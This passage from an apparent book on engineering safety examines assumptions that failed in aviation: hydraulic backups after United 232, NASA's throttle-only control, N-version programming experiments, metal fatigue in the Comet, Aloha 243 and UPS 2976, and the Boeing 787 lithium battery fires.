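In 1990 the FAA ordered airlines to fit a shutoff valve to hydraulic system 3 on every DC-10. If the fluid level drops too far, the valve shuts off the line ahead of the tail and keeps the remaining fluid for the wings. Pilots keep some roll control and can still adjust the angle of the horizontal tail at half speed. Some airlines first installed fuses that block a pipe when fluid rushes out, but these do not react to leaks slower than about 57 litres a minute. The NTSB pointed out that neither device adds protection when a wing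 engine causes the damage.

The FAA also revised its guidance on engine debris but, according to its *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, did not change the certification rules for aircraft or engines. The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in adding more hydraulic systems, although a fourth one had saved the L-1011 in 1981. It wanted backups that used a different source of power. Some later airliners have them. The Airbus A380, for example, has two hydraulic systems and a set of electrically powered actuators, which carry their own small supply of fluid.

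### NASA's thrust-only control

NASA began work in 1989 on software to do what the crew had attempted. The pilot sets a direction and a rate of climb or descent with the autopilot controls. The computer compares these with the aircraft's actual motion and adjusts the engines continuously, including the small changes that damp the phugoid. On the MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, the system required only software changes to existing computers. The prototype had about 300 lines of code, according to Aviation Today's *Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004).

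NASA landed an MD-11 this way in August 1995. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) reports 25 hours of test flights with three landings, some of them with the pilot's hands off the controls. Sixteen pilots flew demonstrations. The tests included flight with all three hydraulic systems switched off, but only at altitude. In later simulator trials of a simpler version, in which pilots turned the aircraft by working the throttles themselves, ten pilots landed successfully in all 20 attempts.

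These results are much better than those pilots achieved with manual throttles. They don't prove the software would have saved everyone on Flight 232, because the test aircraft was undamaged and landed with flaps extended, at around 180 knots in the first two landings. But the software could have relieved the crew of the task the NTSB found pilots could not master.

In November 2003 a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo plane near Baghdad and drained all its hydraulic systems. According to the aviation website Mentour Pilot, the three crew members landed the plane using manual throttles and survived, though it ran off the runway. Manual control can succeed, but one success by a skilled crew is little reason to rely on it.

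NASA's *PCA Emergency Landing System May Make Air Travel Safer* (2005) says manufacturers had decided the system would be valuable in future designs, but it has not become standard equipment. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* attributes this to cost, since total loss of flight controls is so rare. That reason is defensible for new aircraft with electrical backups, but weaker for older aircraft that depend entirely on hydraulics and already have digital engine controls, because the software needs little new equipment. A manufacturer would still have to prove that the software could never interfere with the engines in normal flight.

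### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so installing the same software on three computers does not protect against a design error. In N-version programming, which computer scientists at UCLA proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. The three programs that Butler and Finelli considered are an example. The method relies on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes.

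John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs.

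If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. The failures coincided partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone, and several programmers mishandled the same awkward geometry.

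Their failure counts also show how much voting would have helped:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| Three versions voting, on average | 37 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |

Voting made the system about 19 times more reliable, but it would have made it more than 600 times more reliable if the versions had failed independently. On average, two versions shared about 2 percent of their failures. This fraction, called beta in the beta-factor model, would be low for pumps, but it was enough to remove most of the expected benefit.

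Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, had tested their programs too little, and had not taken the precautions a serious project would take against shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing their work. They said they had examined only whether versions fail independently, and had not claimed that the method was useless. This is a fair answer, because a manufacturer who multiplies failure probabilities needs evidence of independence, and the critics had not produced any. But an experiment on one small program cannot show how many failures the versions of a flight control system would share.

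A later experiment gives the critics some support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions of a program with a total of 61 distinct faults, of which seven appeared in similar form in more than one version. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification that every team had received.

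Cost has also limited the use of N-version programming, since writing three versions costs about three times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes, so developers would have to measure how often the versions fail together before relying on the vote.

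## The Comet, Aloha 243 and UPS 2976: cracks that tests and analysis misjudged

An airliner can have three hydraulic systems but only one fuselage, so its designers need to know how long the metal will last and how it will break. Manufacturers had tests or calculations indicating that a dangerous crack would not develop, or would stop before it did much harm, in the Comet jets lost in 1954, the Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988 and the MD-11 of UPS Flight 2976 in 2025. The manufacturers were wrong each time, and the UPS case is much harder to excuse than the other two.

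### Metal fatigue and two ways to design for it

*Metal fatigue* is the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads, each far too small to break it. An airliner's cabin stretches slightly on every flight because the air pressure is higher inside than outside, and it relaxes during descent. Cracks usually start at corners and the edges of holes, where stress concentrates. For a notch of depth *a* with tip radius *r*, the stress at the tip is roughly 1 + 2√(a/r) times the stress in the surrounding metal. In a round hole *a* equals *r*, so the hole triples the stress at its edge. A crack's tip radius is close to zero, so the crack can keep growing under loads that do not harm the rest of the panel.

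The amount a crack grows on each flight is roughly proportional to (stress range × √length)^m, where m is about 3 to 4 for many aluminium alloys. If m is 4, the growth rate rises with the square of the length. A crack then takes as many flights to grow from 1 mm to 2 mm as it does to grow from 2 mm until the panel breaks. At 10 mm, it has only a tenth as many flights left as it had at 1 mm. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) reports that even modern equipment misses cracks shorter than about 1 mm.

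One way to deal with this is to retire a part before it cracks, which is called *safe-life* design. Engineers test specimens and set a limit well below the lives they measured, and airlines scrap the part at that limit whatever its condition. The fan disk that burst on United 232 was a safe-life part.

*Damage tolerance* assumes the opposite, that the structure already contains a crack. The designer calculates how long the crack will take to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that would break the structure. If that takes 12,000 flights, inspecting every 4,000 gives inspectors about three chances to find it. *Fail-safe* design, an older idea, provides a second path for the load, so that the structure holds together until somebody notices that the first has broken.

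### The Comet's misleading test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, about 0.57 bar above the air outside. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice. Its engineers believed that such a strong cabin would not crack from fatigue in service.

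The company also ran a fatigue test on a front section of the fuselage. By September 1953, after about 18,000 pressurisations, the skin had cracked at the corner of a window. The last 16,000 pressurisations represented about 40,000 hours of flying. But engineers had already used the same section for strength tests, raising the pressure well above its working level about 30 times, sometimes to twice that level.

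On 10 January 1954 a Comet flown by the British airline BOAC broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets, modified them to address fire and other suspected causes, and resumed service on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21. The airline grounded the fleet again, and this time the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate.

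The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then built a water tank around a Comet that had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers filled the cabin with water and pumped in more to reproduce the pressure of a flight. This was much safer than using air, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, because water hardly compresses and so a cabin full of it does not explode when it splits. Hydraulic rams flexed the wings at the same time. According to a 1954 newsreel script in the Learning on Screen archive, the test simulated three hours of flying every five minutes. In June, after about 1,830 cycles in the tank, the cabin split.

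| Fuselage | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | About 3,060, including 1,230 in service |
| Comet lost off Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | About 900 |

The strength tests had made the test section last longer. Suppose that working pressure produces a stress of 250 megapascals at a window corner, and that the metal there starts to stretch permanently at 350. Doubling the pressure would produce 500 if the metal could carry it, but the corner stretches and carries only 350. When the engineers release the pressure, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there falls by the full 500, from 350 in tension to 150 in compression.

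| Stress at the corner (megapascals) | New cabin | Cabin first loaded to twice working pressure |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0 | −150 |
| At working pressure | 250 | 100 |

Each flight still changes the stress by 250, but the peak is much lower and the corner spends part of every cycle in compression, which tends to hold cracks closed. The overload had this effect wherever the stress was high enough to stretch the metal, so it protected the places where an ordinary cabin would crack first. No passenger aircraft had been pressurised to twice working pressure.

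The overload probably doesn't explain everything. The Comet in the tank also lasted more than twice as long as the one lost off Elba. Its cabin had lasted the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. According to Papers Past's *COMET INQUIRY*, a lawyer at the inquiry asked Percy Walker, who ran Farnborough's structures department, whether that test alone would have led him to expect a failure at 2,700 hours, roughly what the Naples aircraft had flown. Fatigue lives vary a lot even between parts made to the same drawing, so a test of one specimen is a poor guide to the weakest aircraft in a fleet. Looking at all the known failures, Walker expected the cabins' lives to be "very short indeed".

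The court of inquiry blamed the Elba accident on fatigue of the pressure cabin, the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955). The court could not definitely explain the Naples accident, where the wreckage was too deep to recover, but thought the same explanation probably applied. Its report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), said that de Havilland could not be blamed, given what engineers knew at the time, for believing that a static strength test gave enough assurance against fatigue.

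The Comet's passenger windows had rounded corners, although popular accounts, and a version in Downer, often blame square ones. The court traced the first break in the Elba aircraft to an opening for radio aerials in the cabin roof. Stress concentration was still the problem. The measured stress near the window corners was about 70 percent of the metal's breaking stress, much higher than de Havilland had estimated. The court recommended that manufacturers use more strain gauges to measure such stresses directly. A year later, the British design rules gained a provision on fatigue testing in direct response to the accidents, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

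### Aloha 243 and the crack that did not turn

Boeing designed the 737 on the assumption that its skin might tear. It attached reinforcing strips called tear straps to the inside of the skin, dividing it into panels about 10 inches (25 cm) square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and run alongside it, so that a flap of skin would open and release the cabin pressure. The fuselage would stay in one piece. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches (about 1 metre).

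On 28 April 1988, about 5.5 metres of the upper fuselage tore away from Aloha Airlines Flight 243 at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the aircraft, but 65 people were injured. It had made 89,680 flights, most of them short, which was more than its design goal of 75,000.

The tear began at a lap joint, where the edges of two skin panels overlap. Boeing had glued and riveted these joints on its early 737s and intended the glue to carry much of the load. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it, but it collected moisture if it was too cold and began to set early if it was too warm. Where the bond failed, salt water got between the panels and corroded the metal, and the rivets had to carry the load instead. Fatigue cracks then started at the rivet holes.

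Engineers call a row of such cracks *multiple-site damage*. Suppose the rivets are 25 mm apart, each hole is 4 mm across, and a 5 mm crack has grown from each side of every hole. An inspector would find no crack longer than 5 mm, but the holes and cracks together take up 14 of every 25 mm along the line. If the metal between two holes breaks, its load moves to the metal between the next two, which may break too. A break along forty holes would make a tear a metre long. A tear strap is designed to stop or turn a single advancing crack, but on Aloha 243 there were already cracks on the far side of the straps.

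Boeing's tests had not revealed this. Engineers expected the largest tear to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open safely, as they had predicted. They also pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal, and found no major cracks. Later they tested an old airframe, and the results again matched their calculations.

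Downer argues that these tests were based on the same assumptions as the design. Boeing's engineers chose the blades because of their theory about how large tears start, so the test could not show what happens when dozens of small cracks join up. They considered pressurisation the main cause of fatigue, so they ran the 150,000 pressurisation cycles on a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had defective bonding and flew in warm, salty air. A longer test of the same kind would have added little. Boeing's later battery tests for the 787 had a similar weakness.

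### What maintenance could have caught

The NTSB gave more weight to maintenance in its 1989 accident report. It found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. Boeing had been warning airlines about corrosion in the lap joints since the early 1970s, and in 1987 it issued an alert proposing that they inspect all of them for cracks. The FAA made inspections compulsory that autumn, but only for the joints near the top of the fuselage, and the one that failed on Flight 243 was lower down. The NTSB criticised the FAA for that decision, and both Boeing and the FAA for the lack of a permanent repair. A passenger also told investigators that she had seen a crack in the skin near the door as she boarded, but had not mentioned it to anyone.

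Downer knows about the criticism of the airline and mostly discounts it. He points out that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that Aloha said it had complied with the FAA's requirements, and that the airline faced few if any sanctions. He thinks close inspection would make most airlines' maintenance look messy.

He is probably right that engineers did not realise how suddenly many short cracks could join, but he goes too far in calling the accident unforeseeable. Boeing and the FAA already knew that these joints were coming apart and cracking, and if the passenger remembered correctly, finding the crack on Flight 243 did not require a better theory of fatigue. The false belief about tear straps may have mattered most by making missed cracks seem tolerable, since everyone expected that, at worst, a flap of skin would open and the cabin would lose pressure.

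Downer also wrote in 2010 that there had never been another incident like Aloha 243. In April 2011, cracks along a row of rivets joined up and opened a hole about 1.5 metres long in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737. Workers had installed a skin panel badly when the aircraft was built. The hole was far smaller than Aloha's and the aircraft landed safely, but multiple-site damage had again gone unnoticed until the skin tore.

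### Rules for ageing aircraft

Before Aloha, airlines could in principle keep an old aircraft flying indefinitely as long as they kept inspecting and repairing it. After the accident, the FAA began ordering airlines to replace or modify parts known to crack, because it no longer trusted inspectors to find every crack in time. Congress passed the Aging Aircraft Safety Act in 1991. Under the rules that followed, the FAA inspects airliners and reviews their records after 14 years in service, and at least every seven years after that. Airlines must also base their inspections of older aircraft on damage tolerance.

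A rule that took effect in January 2011 deals with multiple-site damage more directly. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to set a *limit of validity*, the number of flights or flying hours up to which test evidence and analysis show that widespread fatigue cracking is unlikely. Airlines may not fly the aircraft beyond that limit unless the FAA approves an extension. This brings back part of the safe-life approach, because the limit applies even if inspectors have found no cracks. The limit could still be too high if the tests don't reflect corrosion or bad bonding in real aircraft.

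These rules address cracks spread across an ageing structure. They offer less protection when a manufacturer misjudges what will happen after one part breaks.

### UPS 2976 and the second lug

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo MD-11 lost its left engine as it lifted off from Louisville, Kentucky. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the plane climbed only about 30 feet before hitting buildings south of the runway. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

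The engine hung from a structure called a pylon. At the rear, a bolt through a steel ball joint, or spherical bearing, attached the pylon to the wing. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, sat inside holes in two metal lugs, one in front of the other. A groove around the inside of the race distributed grease but also concentrated stress. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported in January 2026 that fatigue cracks had started all the way around the edge of this groove and covered about 75 percent of the broken surface. Once the race had split in two, the load on the lugs changed and they cracked as well. Both lugs broke as the aircraft lifted its nose, when the tension on them was highest.

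Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, told airlines in a February 2011 service letter that the race had broken four times on three aircraft. It said its review had found that such failures would not threaten safe flight. Boeing offered a new bearing without the groove and recommended it as the replacement for unserviceable ones, but still allowed airlines to install the old type.

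Boeing based this judgment on the belief that if one lug failed, the other would hold. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which covers the NTSB's May 2026 hearing, reports that after mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug in September 2007, Boeing's safety review board told the FAA that "this bearing failure will not cause the lug joint failure". Boeing concluded from its analysis that a crack in a lug would hardly grow and that regular visual inspections would catch any problem. But the two lugs were not independent backups, because they held the same bearing and a broken race could damage both.

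A good deal of evidence counted against Boeing's belief. The first known failure, in 2002, had bent a lug. In the 2007 failure, a lug had a crack too large to grind out, so Boeing recommended replacing the whole bulkhead. Another lug bent in 2008 or early 2009. Neither the 2011 letter nor an earlier one from 2008 mentioned lug damage. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the 2007 lug crack had not entered Boeing's process for reporting safety problems to the agency, and that the conclusion might well have been different if it had. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 event.

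Nobody had a complete list of the bearing failures. NTSB investigators found that ten had occurred before the accident. Airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two reported to both, and had reported one to neither. Boeing formally reviewed only two of the cases, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year across all its aircraft, of which 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action, so a few broken bearings with a reassuring analysis attached were easy to overlook. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, each failure that ended harmlessly could look like evidence that the design was able to tolerate it.

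### The inspection that moved to 29,260 flights

During certification, the manufacturer had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, which are parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness testified that the bearing should have been in the same class, because its failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue. Because of the lugs' classification, airlines had to examine them with specialised equipment, originally by the time an aircraft had made 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise that threshold to 29,260, based on fatigue calculations from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA agreed.

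Five races had broken by then, each after between 6,058 and 13,650 flights, according to AVweb. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said at the hearing that seemingly no one had looked at these failures when considering the change. The accident aircraft had made 21,043 flights. Under the original threshold, UPS would have had to examine its lugs about 1,100 flights earlier. That inspection might have saved the aircraft, though nobody has shown that the cracks were large enough to find at that point.

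The less specialised inspections did not prevent the crash. Mechanics had last visually checked the pylon mount in October 2021, and greased the bearing 17 days before the crash. Boeing had added a check for a displaced race to the maintenance manual, but UPS never required it. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), UPS says it relied on Boeing's statements that the failure did not threaten safe flight and that existing inspections were sufficient. UPS also says Boeing never put the new check in the federally approved maintenance schedule. The contractor that did the work says UPS had told its mechanics to look for corrosion, not for a failed bearing.

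UPS's defence is reasonable up to a point, since the manufacturer had seen the damaged lugs and the airline had not heard about them. But one of the broken races reported in 2008 and early 2009 was on a UPS aircraft, and UPS could have replaced the old bearings without knowing what a broken race would do to the lugs. Boeing's position is weaker because Downer's epistemic accident requires a well-founded belief, and the damaged lugs had been evidence against Boeing's belief since 2002.

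Godlewski's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* reports that Boeing also told the hearing that the MD-11's designers had not considered the complete separation of a pylon from the wing. But in 1979 American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The cause was maintenance damage rather than a broken bearing, but the crash had shown that a pylon could come off and that the aircraft might not survive.

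The FAA grounded the MD-11 and then the similar DC-10 within two weeks of the Louisville crash. Inspectors found displaced bearing races on three other UPS MD-11s and one DC-10. UPS retired its MD-11s, while FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 with new bearings and more frequent inspections. Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. The NTSB had still not determined a probable cause by the first anniversary of the crash in November 2026, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*.

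## The Boeing 787 battery, 2013: a test that did not match the aircraft

Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside one battery cell of the 787, an airliner it first delivered in 2011, would produce smoke but that the failure would not spread to the other cells. It made a similar assumption about the MD-11's engine mount, where it believed that if one lug broke, the lug beside it would hold. In January 2013, battery failures did spread between cells on two 787s within nine days, though nobody was seriously hurt. The main evidence for the battery assumption was a single test in November 2006, on a battery that was not wired as it would be in the aircraft.

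### How one cell can set off the next

The 787 was the first large airliner to use lithium-ion batteries for its main electrical system. It carries two batteries of the same model. The main battery supports essential equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that can supply electricity when the main engines are off. Each battery weighs about 28 kg and has eight cells in an aluminium box. The cells contain a flammable liquid.

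A short circuit heats a battery cell from within. If the cell gets hot enough, its materials react and release more heat than can escape, so the temperature keeps climbing. Engineers call this *thermal runaway*. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes a laboratory test in which a 787 cell reached about 65°C five seconds after the short circuit, 260°C after 27 seconds and 320°C after a minute and a half. Pressure also rises until a thin disc in the side of the cell bursts and releases gas and liquid, which is called venting. Boeing needed to know whether the heat from one cell would push the next into runaway.

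The FAA's existing battery rules did not cover these dangers well, so in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. The second required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

### The nail test of November 2006

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that designed and made the batteries, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent.

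The test differed from real use in several ways. In the aircraft, a ground wire connects the battery's metal box to the electrical return network, but the test battery had no such connection. GS Yuasa ran the test at a typical temperature for the equipment bay, which Boeing later measured at 10 to 15°C, although the battery was approved for use up to 70°C. The test battery was also a preproduction version with a different arrangement of vents. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB found no records of them.

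The result had a large effect on certification. Boeing ranked a battery fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous, so the maximum allowed probability of smoke was a hundred times that of fire. Its analysis found that only overcharging could cause a fire, and the designers added several protections against that. They classed internal short circuits as a cause of smoke without fire.

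Boeing and FAA officials later testified that they had applied the second special condition only to failures that produced both smoke and fire. According to a letter from the NTSB (2014) to the FAA, the certification plan that the FAA approved in January 2007 did not include a test that forced a cell into thermal runaway, because the nail test seemed to show that an internal short circuit would not cause a fire. The omitted test was more severe than the nail test Boeing relied on and could have contradicted its result.

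Two other events could have raised doubts. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of another cell, and the designers added equipment to interrupt charging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a laboratory test of the electrical system, but the failure did not spread. A Boeing representative later cited this result as further evidence that failures stayed within one cell. The NTSB rejected that argument because the engineers had not designed the test to examine what makes a failure spread.

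### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787, delivered 18 days earlier, was parked at a gate in Boston. The passengers and crew had left when cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. A mechanic found two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit (APU) battery. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one of them suffered a minor burn. Seven of the eight cells had vented.

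Boeing had also assumed that the aircraft's ventilation could deal with battery smoke. But the ventilation valves needed electricity, and at the gate the APU was supplying all of it. When the battery failed, the APU shut down, and the valves lost power and could not direct the smoke out of the aircraft.

Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing past 32,000 feet over Japan when the pilots got a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu, and the 137 people on board left by the emergency slides, four of them with minor injuries. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) attributes the damage to thermal runaway in the main battery that began in one cell and spread. The FAA grounded U.S. 787s the day of the landing, and authorities in other countries did the same.

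### Repeating the test

In March 2014 the NTSB had a laboratory repeat the nail test under two sets of conditions, and Japanese investigators ran three more.

| Test | Ground wire | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical for the equipment bay | No |
| NTSB | Yes | 11–14°C | No, but electric arcs welded the cell to the box |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes, to all eight cells |
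| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes, with charger | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes, with charger | 70°C | Yes |

The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the failure had very likely not spread in 2006 because the ground wire was missing. At Takamatsu, according to the board, the first cell swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal brace. Because the box was grounded, a large current could flow through the point of contact, causing arcs that heated the other cells.

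The two Japanese tests at 30°C support this explanation, but the ground wire cannot fully explain the results. In the American tests, the failure spread in a hot battery without a ground wire but not in a cool battery with one. The cool battery also lacked some of the aircraft's other electrical paths to ground. With only one run for each set of conditions, some of the difference could be chance.

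Neither American test reproduced all the damage found in Boston. The test with the hot battery reproduced the spread of failure from cell to cell, and the test with the grounded battery reproduced the arcing. Several conditions probably help a failure spread, and GS Yuasa's test probably left out at least two of them.

Test results also depend on how engineers start the short circuit. The NTSB compared a nail, a tool that dents the cell without piercing it, and a small heating pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the cell ranged from about 240 to 375°C across these tests. A battery that survives a nail test might therefore fail after a more energetic short circuit.

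### Checking the predicted failure rate

Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. By the day of the Takamatsu landing, the aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number of events in that time was 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.0052.

As with failure-free testing, the chance of seeing no events is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number. The chance of seeing exactly one is μe^(−μ), and the chance of seeing at least two is what remains:

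1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.000013

That is about one in 75,000, using the unrounded figure for μ. If the estimate applied to each battery separately, the expected number doubles because every aircraft has two batteries, and the chance rises to about one in 19,000. Under either reading, what happened would have been an extraordinary coincidence if Boeing's estimate was right, though neither figure is the probability that it was right.

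Two events are too few to establish the real rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about once in 7,000 hours to once in 213,000 hours. Even the lowest rate in that range is about 47 times Boeing's estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the two failures were unrelated, but they may have been related. Both aircraft were based in Tokyo, both failures happened in January, and the batteries came from the same manufacturer. A shared cause such as cold weather or a production fault would make two failures close together less surprising. The estimate would still be wrong, because it was supposed to cover ordinary winters and ordinary production.

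The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design that GS Yuasa had made, none of which had failed. A record without failures can support only a limited claim, but this one was not obviously too short. A 787 has 16 cells in its two batteries, so showing with 95 percent confidence that a cell on the aircraft would vent less than once in 10 million flight hours takes about 480 million cell-hours without a failure. Fourteen thousand cells would accumulate that in roughly four years of continuous use.

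It was less clear that the record applied to an aircraft. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its materials, and judged that industrial and aircraft use would be similar. The NTSB accepted the statistical method as normal industry practice but found no documented comparison of the demands the two uses would place on the cells. For example, industrial cells do not go through the altitude changes that aircraft batteries do on every flight.

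### A fix for an unknown cause

Investigators never established what caused the short circuits, partly because the heat had destroyed much of the evidence. They did find several possible causes:

- The windings inside the cells had wrinkles, which can encourage deposits of lithium metal that eventually connect the electrodes.
- Welding at the factory could leave metal particles in the cells.
- During simulated APU starts, one poorly connected joint reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the plastic film that separates the electrodes.
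- Cold weather may have encouraged lithium deposits.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, thought the NTSB had given too much weight to some of these. It pointed out that nobody had found metal particles in the Boston battery or proved that wrinkles caused the deposits. It called the short circuit a "way point" and wanted the official findings to acknowledge that the root cause was unknown. The BEA's technical advisers included Thales, the French company that had hired GS Yuasa, so its comments came partly from an interested party, but it was right about the root cause.

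Boeing therefore could not rely on removing the cause. In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign with three aims and required US airlines to install it before flying the aircraft again.

| Aim | Main changes | Does it depend on knowing the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer short circuits | Narrower voltage range, more secure terminals, better drainage, stricter manufacturing and acceptance tests | Largely |
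| No spread between cells | More insulation around each cell, vents in the battery box | Less, but the insulation has to withstand the hottest failure |
| No harm to the aircraft | Sealed stainless steel enclosure with a duct to the outside | No, if it can contain the failure of all eight cells |

If a cell vents into the enclosure, the pressure bursts a metal disc and the gas leaves the aircraft through the duct. The disc needs no electricity, unlike the valves that stopped working in Boston. Engineers only have to establish how much heat, gas and pressure eight cells can produce, not list every way a cell can fail. American nuclear utilities used similar reasoning after Fukushima when they planned for a loss of power whatever its cause.

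There were reasonable objections to returning the aircraft to service on this basis. Without knowing the cause, nobody could say how much rarer the short circuits would become. An enclosure also protects the aircraft from a failing battery but does not keep the battery working. At Takamatsu, a switch that connects the battery to the aircraft had opened when the designers did not expect it to, very likely because a cell had vented. The Japan Transport Safety Board wanted the FAA to assess how this could affect flight and to reconsider the risk of losing all electrical power.

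The enclosure also relied on design assumptions, and these needed better tests than the one in 2006. Boeing's tests included a full battery venting inside the enclosure with its duct. According to the NTSB, Boeing's description of the certification tests was consistent with the recommendations the board issued the following year. The decision to resume flights was therefore defensible, even though the batteries might keep failing more often than Boeing had predicted.

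One did fail on 14 January 2014, on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. A single cell vented, and the enclosure held the liquid that leaked out. This was good evidence for the containment, though one cell failing is a much easier case than eight failing together. The event was also further evidence against the original failure rate of one event in 10 million hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 200,000 hours since Takamatsu, so at that rate the chance of even one more event was under 2 percent.

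A joint review by Boeing and the FAA concluded in March 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety. Eight months later, the NTSB blamed the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and on the FAA's failure to notice this. The original battery's service record supports the NTSB's finding.

### Making the assumption visible

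Boeing's engineers had considered whether a failure could spread, so at least some people knew they were making this assumption. But the safety assessment they completed in 2009 did not state it or explain why it should hold in all conditions. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was using already called for manufacturers to justify their assumptions or build in extra caution, as the 2024 version does. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA did not notice the omission.

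The NTSB thought a clear trail from each special condition to the evidence for it would probably have exposed the gap. For the second condition, it might have looked like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure |
| Possible failure | A short circuit sends one cell into thermal runaway |
| Assumption | The other seven cells will not follow |
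| Evidence | One nail test on an ungrounded preproduction battery at ordinary temperature |
| Still needed | Repeated tests on the final battery, wired as in the aircraft, at up to 70°C |

The board wanted the FAA to cover assumptions in guidance and training for its own engineers, and in its training for the company engineers who approve work on its behalf. It also recommended that Boeing change how it checks the conclusions of its safety assessments for new technology, and that manufacturers discuss important assumptions with the FAA while they are still planning certification. The board found no discussion of a failure spreading from cell to cell in the minutes it reviewed from monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA.

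A manufacturer that cannot be sure of an assumption can also design the system to limit the harm if the assumption is wrong. An industry guideline in use during the 787's certification included this option. Boeing did this with a steel enclosure for the battery, but only after the assumption had failed.

People outside aviation might have caught the error sooner. By 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the US Department of Energy had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which might spread to other cells. The FAA had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide which tests the battery needed. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts early in the certification of new technology, before the design becomes hard to change.

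## Qantas 72, 2008, and the Airbus A320 recall, 2025: flight computers acting on corrupted data

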